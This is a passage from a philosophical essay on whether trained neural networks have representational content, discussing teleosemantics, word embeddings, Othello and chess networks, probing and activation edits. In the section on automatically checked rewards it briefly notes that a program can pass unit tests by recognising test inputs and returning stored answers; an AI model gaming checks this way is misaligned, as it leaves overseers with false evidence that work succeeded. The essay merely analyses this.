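This helps with the objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu grants that selection itself involves no representation, but argues that the theory applies only to states that some later process already uses to guide behaviour, and that this organised use is part of what needs explaining. But in the two-weight network there is hardly any such use at the start. It develops in small steps, and we can describe each step without mentioning content.

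Wu could reply that such use is still too simple, because a representation in Wu's sense must be able to fail by the system's own standards, not merely by an observer's. During training the loss measures every error, but the training algorithm computes it outside the model, and after training nothing computes it. By this standard, a model with fixed weights might never misrepresent anything. But this requirement is stricter than Millikan's or Shea's, since Millikan's frog is wrong about a pellet whether or not anything in the frog detects the mistake.

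### What copying finished weights adds

After training, developers copy the weights onto many machines. Other people may download them, share them, or train them further. This copying is much closer to reproduction in Millikan's sense, since people make new copies because earlier ones were useful, and they abandon models that disappoint them. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that design and implementation choices arguably subject models to at least as much selection as other human artefacts undergo.

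People choose whole models, though, much as natural selection acts on whole animals. A model's useless features spread along with its useful ones, just as the heart's noise spread along with its pumping. Copying can therefore give a function only to features that help explain why people kept the model. It could also favour features the loss never measured, such as those that produce a tone users like.

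If copying alone gave features their functions, the thousandth copy of a model could have features with proper functions while the original had none, even though the two files were identical. It seems more sensible to say that learning gave the features their functions and copying preserved them. Coelho Mollo and Millière take a similar view of models like Flamingo, which connects an image-processing component to a language model whose weights stay fixed. They argue that if the language model's states already had content, the combined system inherits it.

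### Useful features and by-products

A feature can be easy to find in a trained network without having helped it. Landau and Keren cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and any property a researcher looks for. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the similarity others had reported between models disappeared. Other directions in the activations are side effects of useful ones. When the network computes something helpful, many directions change at the same time, just as a beating heart moves the chest.

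Training often includes weight decay, a mild pressure against useless structure that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. For the two-weight network, this adds −ηλu to the change in u and −ηλv to the change in v, where λ is the strength of the decay. The product uv then settles at 0.6 − λ, which is 0.5 if λ is 0.1. With the same λ and a correlation of only 0.05, the feature would disappear. So a connection that survives weight decay has usually helped reduce the training error, but a by-product can also survive if it depends on the same weights as something useful.

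Researchers could learn more from checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Biologists rarely have such good evidence, because they can't dissect a frog's ancestors. At each checkpoint, researchers could look for a truth direction, remove it and measure how much the loss rises. If removing the direction raised the loss somewhat even when it was weak, and later layers then came to depend on it more and more, that would be good evidence that training kept the direction because of its effect on the loss. If removing it never affected the loss, the direction is probably a by-product.

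An even better experiment would restart training from a checkpoint, using data altered so that the direction no longer helped, and see whether the direction faded. Removing a direction from the finished model can't replace this kind of experiment, because it shows only what the direction does now, which may not be why it is there.

Small networks give some idea of what such histories look like. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its examples, then switched to a general method that places numbers on a circle and adds them by moving around it. The memorised answers already fitted the training examples, so accuracy on those examples can't have favoured the new method. Weight decay probably did, because a general method can work with smaller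 weights than memorised sums need.

A training history of this kind shows that a feature helped to lower the loss. It does not establish what the feature was tracking at the time, and the same checkpoints may be consistent with several answers.

### Identical weights reached by chance

If functions depend on history, two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a language-model version of the swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 example of a physical duplicate of a person formed by chance. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of a match is roughly 1 in 2 to the power of 128 billion, but the case still shows what the theory implies. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the accidental model's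 states would have no content, because no process connected them with the world or determined which of its outputs counted as correct.

They also consider a model that has only had pre-training but, by luck, ends up with the same weights as a model that has also had post-training. On their view, the first model would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but any states that got their content from post-training in the second model would have none in the first.

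Critics of teleosemantics often treat such cases as a reason to reject the theory. The accidental model would answer every question as the trained one does, and every probe and ablation would give the same result. If a truth direction explains the trained model's answers, it seems it should explain the accidental model's answers too. A defender can reply that the direction explains how both models produce their answers, but that the frequent success of those answers has an explanation only in the trained model and is a coincidence in the accidental one.

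Shea's swampman soon gains content by learning. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn, so an accidental duplicate of one could answer questions for years without acquiring any content, unless someone trained it further or people began to copy it because it was useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) would begin to supply the missing functions.

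This has only modest practical consequences for experiments on models. Measuring activations alone cannot show that a feature has a function. But researchers know that actual models were trained, and often roughly how, so they can combine that with evidence about what the feature does.

### From text to the world

Suppose training does select features. In the two-weight network, it selected for a correlation with the target t, and in pre-training the target is the next token. A feature that helps predict tokens might therefore have only the function of tracking patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this worry as a new form of Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word only in other Chinese words.

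Their answer begins with the causal link between text and the world. People write about what they have seen and done, so their text bears traces of it. This link is indirect, but so are many of our own links to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they have heard or read about it. On this view, the same causal chain extends through text to a language model.

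An indirect link can supply information, but teleosemantics also requires selection. Here Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it serves by doing so. An ultimate function might be to describe something accurately or to solve a practical problem. Their clearest argument that models have such functions concerns post-training, and they illustrate it with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers. Judges pick the more truthful answer in each pair. If A is the answer they prefer and B the other one, the loss is

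−log σ(β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

where p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss makes A more likely relative to B. States that carry information about the world help the model to favour truthful answers, so training strengthens them for that reason. They can have this function even in a model that still makes many factual mistakes.

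Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. He argues that it isn't why language models are so impressive, and that it would be odd if it determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content and a complex system could do remarkable things without any. In a 2026 post about their paper, they also observe that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do, which weakens Grindrod's premise.

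They are more tentative about pre-training. The same fact can appear in many different sentences, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the fact than by memorising the sentences. Training may therefore favour features that track facts. But they find this argument most plausible where strict rules govern the text, such as records of board games, and they doubt that it covers everything a general language model reads. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) is also cautious, calling it a live empirical possibility that models trained only on text have structural correspondences that help to explain their success at a task. Like Shea, it counts only structural correspondences of this kind.

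### Whose standard the training applied

The argument from post-training depends entirely on which answer the judges prefer. The formula has no term for the facts about Australia, so those facts make a difference only if they affect the judge, who may be wrong about them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, attacks this weak point from within teleosemantics. It concludes that the features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe.

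SmartCredit is a simple example of the problem. Its designers trained it to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given to millions of past applicants. When it gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, the score could mean that she is a poor risk, or only that an assessor would have thought so. If the designers had instead trained it on whether past borrowers repaid their loans, the second reading would be much less plausible.

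Shea's practical test seems at first to support the critics. Suppose judges correctly assess 90% of answers. A state that tracked the truth perfectly would lead to the preferred answer 90% of the time, while one that tracked the judges' opinions perfectly would lead to it every time. Making the state track opinion better would therefore help more than making it track truth better.

But this assumes that the model can predict the judges' mistakes. If they are random slips, the model can't tell from the question or the answers when one will occur, so no state can do better than 90%, and tracking the truth is as good a strategy as any. Tracking opinion has the advantage only where mistakes are systematic, as when many judges believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The same goes for pre-training, where learning a widespread mistake helps the model predict what people write. So the critics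 have a strong case where popular errors are predictable. Where errors are unpredictable, training may not favour either content over the other, much as evolution left it open whether the frog's state is about small dark things or about food.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a cruder version of the argument that models are connected to the world only through people. It points out that people can easily distort what reaches a model through its training data and feedback, so nothing guarantees that the model's states correspond to the world. It treats models' fabrications as further evidence that they don't represent the world. But teleosemantics doesn't require such a guarantee. The calls of Papineau's nervous monkeys meant "eagle" even though the monkeys were usually wrong about eagles.

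Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training is selection and asks what it selects for. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so its success depends on the same world that its states are about. Human raters score a language model's answers. They have first-hand experience of the world, but the model receives only a score for its text, so its connection to the world derives from theirs.

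Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars, where gravity is 38% as strong as on Earth and going outside without protection is fatal. The settlers soon use words like "heavy" and "outside" differently, but the model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air, at least until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

The Mars case is less damaging than it looks. On Millikan's theory, a frog moved to a place where every small dark thing was a pellet would be wrong every time. Bad advice about fresh air likewise suggests that the model's states are out of date, and it is hard to see how they could be out of date if they weren't about anything.

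Cojocariu also says that in living things, the system that represents is always the system whose needs set the standard. Domestic animals are an exception. People bred dogs to find truffles, and a dog that missed them lost its chance to breed because its owner was disappointed, not because it went hungry. It would be strange to conclude that the dog's states are about its owner's opinions. But the owner could dig to check for a truffle, while a rater who scores an answer from memory makes no such check.

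### Rewards without raters

Developers can also train models on tasks that a computer can check. A model might write a program, for example, which the computer then runs against unit tests, small checks of whether the program gives the right results for particular inputs. For mathematics, a proof checker can verify that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. A simple form of reinforcement learning uses the result like this:

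change in weights = η × (R − b) × gradient of log p(y)

Here y is the program or proof, p(y) is the probability the model gave it, R is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and b is the average reward. If a quarter of attempts pass, a success counts for 0.75 and a failure for −0.25. No rater scores the attempts, so whether anyone would have found them convincing doesn't affect the reward.

The conclusion that fine-tuned features represent human beliefs doesn't carry over easily to this case. A program that divides by zero crashes whatever people think of it, so a feature that tracks division by zero helps because of what the computer will do. Human beliefs can still affect training because people usually write the tests, and if a test requires a wrong result, training will favour programs that give it. But this affects only what the test gets wrong, and once someone has stated a theorem, opinion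 has even less effect on whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

Cojocariu's argument also relies on raters, who play no part here. A program doesn't pass because it reads well, so "linguistic adequacy", his name for what training selects for, no longer describes the standard. He could still object that the model has no body and nothing at stake, and has never encountered anything the way a child encounters dogs. That is a different objection, and it goes beyond what Millikan and Shea require. It would presumably also apply to the robot-control models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in their 2026 post, including Google's Gemini Robotics, even though training favours some of their states because they help a robot act successfully. Cojocariu holds that adding a camera to a system trained on large batches of data produces sensory data but not experience.

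Automatic checks suit Coelho Mollo and Millière's account best, but they have limits. Training selects for passing the check, and a program can pass by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. A feature might then track what the tests cover instead of whether the program works. The checks also cover few subjects. They could give functions to features that track errors in code or gaps in proofs, but no unit test depends on whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. A truth direction for statements about cities would get a function from these checks only if the model also used it for code or proofs, which a researcher would have to show.

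### Output words and internal states

Doubts about a model's internal features don't have to extend to the words it produces. Grindrod thinks much of the debate applies the wrong kind of theory, because philosophers have asked whether language models meet the conditions for mental content instead of asking what gives words their meaning. An ant that happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't said anything about Nero. But Grindrod argues that a language model draws on an existing language, and that this can be enough for its words to have meaning even if it has no mental states.

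Grindrod supports this with two theories of language. On Millikan's, a word gets its function from a history of copying, and a model that learned "Canberra" from people's sentences and uses it as they do seems to continue that history. The other theory comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. He distinguished people whose direct dealings with a person or thing sustain the use of its name from people who only pick the name up from others. On this theory, a model can only belong to the second group, but it can still use names meaningfully.

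Coelho Mollo and Millière look to a language model's internal states to explain what its output means, rather than the reverse. They do so because a model writes sentences that no one has written before, unlike a photocopier, whose output means what its human author meant. Grindrod answers that an existing language can supply meaning for new sentences too, since people also build them from old words.

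If Grindrod is right, a model's meaningful sentences are no evidence that its features have content. The word "Canberra" has a history of public use that a direction at layer 12 of a model lacks, since nobody copied the direction from earlier speakers and users never see it. A model could write a meaningful but false sentence about Sydney even if nothing inside it represented Sydney or whether the sentence was true.

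## Word embeddings and board-game networks as test cases

Researchers can't easily tell what training selected a feature for in a large language model, because the training text covers so many subjects and many later layers could be using the feature. This is easier in smaller networks, where researchers know exactly what training rewarded and can often identify which parts produce an internal state and which parts use it. Two especially useful examples are word2vec, an early program that gives each word a vector, and transformers that predict the next move in a board game.

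### How word2vec learns its vectors

In 2013, the computer scientist Tomáš Mikolov and his colleagues published word2vec, a program that gives each word one fixed vector, called its embedding. It depends on the idea that the contexts in which a word occurs are a guide to its meaning. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) traces this idea to linguists of the 1950s.

In one common version, the program moves through a text and collects pairs of words that occur close together. The sentence "the cat drank milk" might supply the pair "cat" and "drank". For each real pair, the program makes k false ones by putting "cat" with random words, such as "tax". The network's task is to tell real pairs from false ones. Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the central word and u for when it is the neighbour, and the network estimates the probability that w and c are a real pair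 as

σ(v_w · u_c)

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the vector v for "cat" is (0.5, 1) and the vector u for "drank" is (2, 0). Their dot product is 1, so the estimated probability that the pair is real is σ(1), or about 0.73. The pair is real, so the estimate is 0.27 too low. Gradient descent adds η × 0.27 × (2, 0) to the vector for "cat", which becomes (0.554, 1) if η is 0.1. If "dog" also occurs near "drank", its vector moves in the same direction. For false pairs, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the other word's vector instead. After millions of steps, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors.

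We can also work out where training would end if the vectors had enough dimensions and the program drew its false neighbours in proportion to how common they are:

v_w · u_c = log(P(c near w) / P(c)) − log k

For example, suppose "milk" makes up 2% of the words near "cat" but only 0.1% of all words. The ratio is 20, so with k = 5 the product settles at log(20/5) = log 4, or about 1.39. A perfect set of embeddings would therefore be a compressed table of how much more often each word appears near "cat", "dog" and other words than in general.

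### What a word embedding represents

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Fintan Mallory (2026) applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm of this kind. He argues that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, and that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

The algorithm makes this conclusion understandable. The training procedure is a natural choice of producer, since it writes the vector for "cat". The consumer is then the step that multiplies this vector by those of possible neighbours to separate real pairs from false ones. A vector helped with this only by matching the word's actual neighbours, so the least detailed explanation of past success has to mention the words near "cat" but need not mention cats. The directive content would presumably be something like "score 'drank' highly and 'tax' low".

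A longer explanation would include cats, since people write "cat" near "milk" partly because cats drink milk. But their role is like that of the lamp's brightness in Shea's workbench example, which mattered only because it correlated with position. If the training text consisted of fairy tales in which cats wear boots, a vector for "cat" that gave "boots" a high score would be correct. A vector could still misrepresent the text, as when the vector for a very rare word ends training close to its random starting point and gives high scores to neighbours the word never has.

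Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. The whole vector for "king" concerns all the neighbours of "king", while its position along one direction might concern only whether "he" or "she" is the more common neighbour. The same distinction applies to truth directions. A probe finds one direction, but the whole activation vector may also carry much information about the statement's topic and wording.

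Single coordinates of an embedding are poor candidates for features. If we rotated all the vectors together, every coordinate would change, but every product v · u would stay the same, and so would every output. It is therefore not obvious what in an embedding serves as the vehicle of representation, a question Mallory had planned to discuss in an earlier talk on word2vec at Umeå University.

His last claim is that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. In the same way, turning a bee's dance by 10 degrees turns the nectar direction it indicates by 10 degrees. The best-known example with word vectors is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". For the perfect embeddings above, adding "woman" minus "man" multiplies the frequency of each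 neighbour c by P(c near woman) / P(c near man). If "she" is ten times as common near "woman" as near "man", the new vector describes a word used like "king" but with "she" nearby ten times as often, which is roughly how "queen" is used. The transformation is systematic, but it turns one description of neighbours into another and doesn't need to involve monarchs.

This verdict depends on which consumer we choose. People usually discard the u vectors after training and use the embeddings for something else. A search engine might use them to find synonyms, which helps its users only if words with similar vectors have similar meanings. If people kept a set of embeddings because it did this well, the embeddings might come to represent facts about meaning. There is a further dispute about whether the designers' intentions also help determine what an artefact represents.

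### Reading a board from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Black can open with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. The game record lists this move only as "C5", so a reader has to work out what happened to D5.

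Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million of these records, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network received one token per move and no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because another network trained without games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

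The team then trained a probe for each tile to tell whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network. This suggested that Othello-GPT encodes the board in a nonlinear form.

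Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was labelling the discs by colour. When they instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. Black discs belong to the player about to move on only half of the turns, so a direction for "mine" can't also be a direction for "black".

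A consumer-based theory would also favour the new labels. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so the layers that find legal moves need to distinguish the mover's discs from the opponent's, but they do not need information about which player is black.

### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, both teams changed it. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the desired state to the residual stream x at every layer:

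x′ = x + α × (direction for "this tile is mine")

They did this in 1,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead of changing its owner, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, which they also tried on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best evidence about content in the early studies because it counts against the view that the internal state represents only a pattern in the list of moves. No list of legal moves leads to these boards, so the edited state had no such pattern to represent, yet the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on them.

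The effect of a disc on D5 depends on the discs around it. It makes C5 legal in one position and a different move legal in another, and often it makes no difference. A direction that has the right effect in a thousand different positions therefore seems to represent the state of a tile, which later layers combine with the states of other tiles. This counts against a critic's objection that each direction instead represents which token is likely next.

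Parts of the producer are easy to find. A probe for empty tiles was right 76.8% of the time before the first attention step and 98.9% of the time after it, because the attention heads copy earlier moves to the current position. The line between producer and consumer is harder to draw. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes two steps, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) instead compares the process to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually write the board while several layers also read it. This would explain why edits work better across several layers than at one. In one case shown by Li and colleagues, the layer after an edit put the original disc back, so they had to repeat the edit.

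The network may also use something besides the board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty tile is a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board still reduced the errors in these positions from 1.99 to 0.11, so if the network does use a simpler method, it uses the board as well.

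### What newer Othello studies add

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. With enough data, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The activations of different models also matched closely after a linear transformation, which Yuan and Søgaard regard as stronger evidence of an internal board than probes had provided. It is weaker in one important respect, because they compared final-layer activations, which lead directly to the next move. Those activations could be similar just because the networks predict the same moves.

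In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide better evidence about use. They trained networks on two sets of rules at once, so that the same list of moves could lead to different boards. In one variant, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Directions found using ordinary Othello changed the network's predictions in the variant nearly as well as directions found using the variant. So the later layers seem to respond to a tile's state in much the same way under both sets of rules.

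In another experiment, half of the games used scrambled names for the tiles. The directions for the two vocabularies looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, but rotating one set raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learns an abstract structure that doesn't depend on surface tokens. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because word2vec doesn't use the spelling of words either. If we renamed every word in its training text, it could learn the same arrangement of vectors, which would still describe which words appear near each other.

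*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) proposes that the direction for each tile and colour is the product of a vector for the tile and a vector for the colour, and tests this by swapping one product for another inside the network. If this is right, the board directions are related by a common rule, as bee dances with different angles and durations are.

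### Chess and the limits of the board

Chess is a harder game, and the networks trained on it have had more realistic data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million games people had played online. Linear probes on the larger network correctly identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

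Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. Without this edit, about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, because the network usually still moved that piece. The edit raised the share to 92%. It also blurred the positions of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

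Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reach a much more negative conclusion. They trained 24 chess networks and tested them against a program that chose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests, but these attacks could make every network play an illegal move, and most networks did so in almost every game. One of the most reliable failed in just under 40% of games against the strongest attack, and in 86% when each game began with 60 random moves.

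These failures don't show that the networks lack a representation of the board. Papineau's nervous monkeys were usually wrong about eagles, and a state can represent the board even if a clever opponent can make the network fail. A more serious problem is that the boards the probes decoded often seemed unrelated to the failures. In the networks trained on the most data, at most 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the decoded board too, and the network made it anyway. On a consumer-based theory, such an illegal move is not a case of misrepresentation, because either the state has no consumer or the consumer went wrong.

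Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their networks. That goes further than their evidence, because they probed only the last layer. Karvonen decoded the board most accurately at layer 6 of an eight-layer network and layer 12 of a 16-layer one. The board decoded from the last layer may be left over from one that earlier layers have already used. Balogh and Jelasity would need to edit those earlier layers to rule this out.

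### Whether the match does any work

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams explains what a match between activations and the world would need to count as representation. Such matches are common. In BERT and similar models, for example, the distances between the vectors for colour words modestly resemble the distances between the colours themselves.

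For Williams, later processing has to respond to the relations in question. Someone could map the slightly different shades of a person's neurons onto nearby objects, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. The system's success must also depend on the match. Distances in a frog's brain could happen to match distances between asteroids, but the match would not help the frog, even if its brain responded to the distances inside it.

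The match could also come from the text, because how people use "turquoise" and "navy" depends on how those colours look. A network that had learned only how people use colour words would then have vectors arranged somewhat like the colours. On Mallory's analysis, this is the case for a word embedding, which matches part of the world but was useful because it matched the text.

Board-game networks do better on both of Williams's conditions. The edits show that later layers respond to the network's internal board, and one of Karvonen's results suggests that the network's success depends on that board matching the real one. When he made the internal board less accurate by deleting a piece from the larger network's activations, the share of its moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%.

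The evidence is less complete for ordinary language models. Williams discusses an experiment in which researchers extracted a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model processed other questions. The vector led to "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia", but it had no effect in 37% of cases. So the models respond to a relation between vectors, but that relation could match the one between countries and their capitals, or just the one between words that people often write together.

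### Whether a text predictor can have a task in the world

A system confined to text may not be able to succeed or fail at anything beyond text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages of two stranded people. It learns when to send the word "coconut" but has no way to connect the word with coconuts.

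Williams replies that a system's task depends on what its training stabilised. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that kept answering "Warsaw" would fail at the task of naming the capital but succeed at the task of predicting what people write. Pre-training would still reward "Warsaw". Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks that training on human ratings can give a model tasks that concern the world, not just text.

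A pre-trained model might still represent real capitals as a step towards predicting text. Williams suggests adjusting its activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of words that most often occur together, such as "Australia" and "Sydney". If the model has only been pre-trained, the better match is the one that improves its predictions of text, whether or not the predicted text is true.

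Researchers have come close to doing this with locations. In 2023 a team pushed the activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. Williams points out that the team measured whether the answers were true, although the models were trained only to predict text. The team also didn't test whether a match with word statistics would have mattered more.

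### Why one network is about text and the other about a board

Word2vec and Othello-GPT both learned only from sequences of tokens, without human ratings, so the difference between them must come from how each uses its internal states.

A word embedding is multiplied only once to produce a prediction, and the correct prediction depends on statistics about neighbouring words. The training goal leaves nothing else for the embedding to track. In Othello, the next move depends on a rule that applies to the whole board. A state that tracks one tile doesn't predict any particular move by itself. It is useful because later layers combine it with states that track other tiles. The position of the discs therefore explains the network's success more directly than which moves tend to follow which.

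*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as maintaining an internal representation of the external state of the board. The board is external only in a thin sense, because a program generated the 20 million games without a physical board. But the program had to track the position to choose legal moves, so the position existed outside the network and helped determine the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore have good reason to use board games as their main example of pre-training that selects for more than patterns in text.

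The Othello example is also unusually favourable, because tracking the board never conflicts with predicting the text. The position can't change unless someone makes a move, and every move adds a token to the record. Tracking a country's capital can conflict with predicting text, since Poland could change its capital while people went on writing "Warsaw". The same conflict arises for a truth direction whenever people widely believe something false.

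Karvonen's chess network learned to predict moves by players of very different strengths, so the best prediction was sometimes a blunder. Karvonen found a direction in the network's activations that tracked the players' skill. Starting from boards set up with 20 random moves, the larger version of the network won 16.7% of its games against a weak chess engine, and pushing its activations towards high skill raised this to 43.2%. The network could play better from these positions than it normally did, but its training had never rewarded good chess as such.

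## Turning the theory into tests of information, use and misrepresentation

In the board-game experiments, researchers edited a network's internal state and checked whether its moves changed as they should. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding published a general method, based on this kind of experiment, for testing whether part of a language model represents a property. The method takes conditions that most philosophers of representation accept and restates each one so that researchers can check it.

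### Splitting a model in two

Harding cuts the model at some point, for example at the residual stream after layer 12 for the last token of a sentence. The encoder is everything before the cut and turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), while the decoder is everything after it and turns h(s) into an output. They roughly correspond to Millikan's producer and consumer, except that Harding doesn't require them to have adapted to each other.

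The candidate representation is the whole pattern of activations, meaning the set of vectors h(s) for all inputs s. We can learn nothing from a single vector without a way of decoding it, much as a single bee dance means nothing apart from the rule that covers all the dances.

The method also needs a task, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A property is a set of labels, such as "singular" and "plural", and each input has a true label. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

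- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an individual activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She sees these as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition. But she thinks language model researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

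One of her examples is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT has to fill the gap, and it correctly gives a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". The property is whether the subject is singular or plural. The sentence is a good test because a model that just matched the verb to the nearest noun, the plural "children", would choose "wave".

### What a probe's loss guarantees

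The amount of information that activations h carry about a property Z is their mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before we know the activation, measured in bits. If half of the subjects are singular, it is 1 bit. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation, and it is hard to calculate for vectors of thousands of numbers. But a probe's expected loss on new examples can't be lower than H(Z | h), if the loss is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the true label. This gives a lower bound:

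I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

A probe that always gives the true label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about the subject's number. A probe that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, so the lower bound is zero. This doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

Harding counts the Information criterion as met if some probe's loss on new examples is below a threshold. The truth probe on Llama-3-8B would presumably pass, but a probe alone can't show that the other two criteria are met.

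### Removing the information

To test for use, a researcher changes the activation so that it says less about the property, and then checks whether the output gets worse. Suppose a probe reads the activation for "The man with the children" and gives "singular" a probability of 0.9. The entropy of its answer, which measures how uncertain it is, is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

An ablation must raise this entropy for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how the decoder reads grammatical number. If the probability of "singular" falls to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels.

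The ablation must also leave every other property alone. Harding checks this with probes for those properties, whose outputs should be nearly the same before and after. In her example sentence, if the ablation also scrambled BERT's information about which noun goes with which verb, BERT might assign "waves" and "wave" about the same probability, but that wouldn't show that it had been using the subject's number.

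If the ablation meets both conditions and the model uses the subject's number, the output must get worse, with the probability of "waves" falling relative to that of "wave". The two probabilities should end up about equal if the decoder has no other basis for choosing between them. If the output stays the same, the model doesn't, on this test, use the information for this sentence.

The definition is slightly too loose because it only requires higher entropy. An edit that lowered the probability of "singular" from 0.9 to 0.3 would raise the entropy to 0.88 bits and so count as an ablation, but it would also change the reading to "plural". The output would then get worse because the decoder received false information. Setting the probability to 0.5 avoids this problem.

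### Correcting a wrong reading

Now suppose that BERT chooses the wrong verb for a similar sentence, and that the probe gives the true label, "singular", a probability of only 0.2. The activation may have misrepresented the subject as plural. To test this, a researcher pushes the activation towards the true label. Harding measures the distance between the true label and the probe's answer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When one label is certainly correct, the divergence is simply −log₂ of the probability the probe gives it:

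before the correction: −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.32 bits

after the correction to 0.7: −log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.51 bits

As with ablation, the divergence must fall for every plausible probe while other properties stay the same. If the activation misrepresented the subject's number, BERT must now give the right verb a higher probability. If it doesn't, the mistake probably has another cause.

Misrepresentation is different from having no representation at all. If BERT didn't represent number, no probe would succeed across the whole set of sentences. In a case of misrepresentation, the activations are informative in general, but the decoder assigns the wrong meaning to this one. The measure of goodness therefore gives a reason to call the state wrong, which correlation alone couldn't do for Joan's cat.

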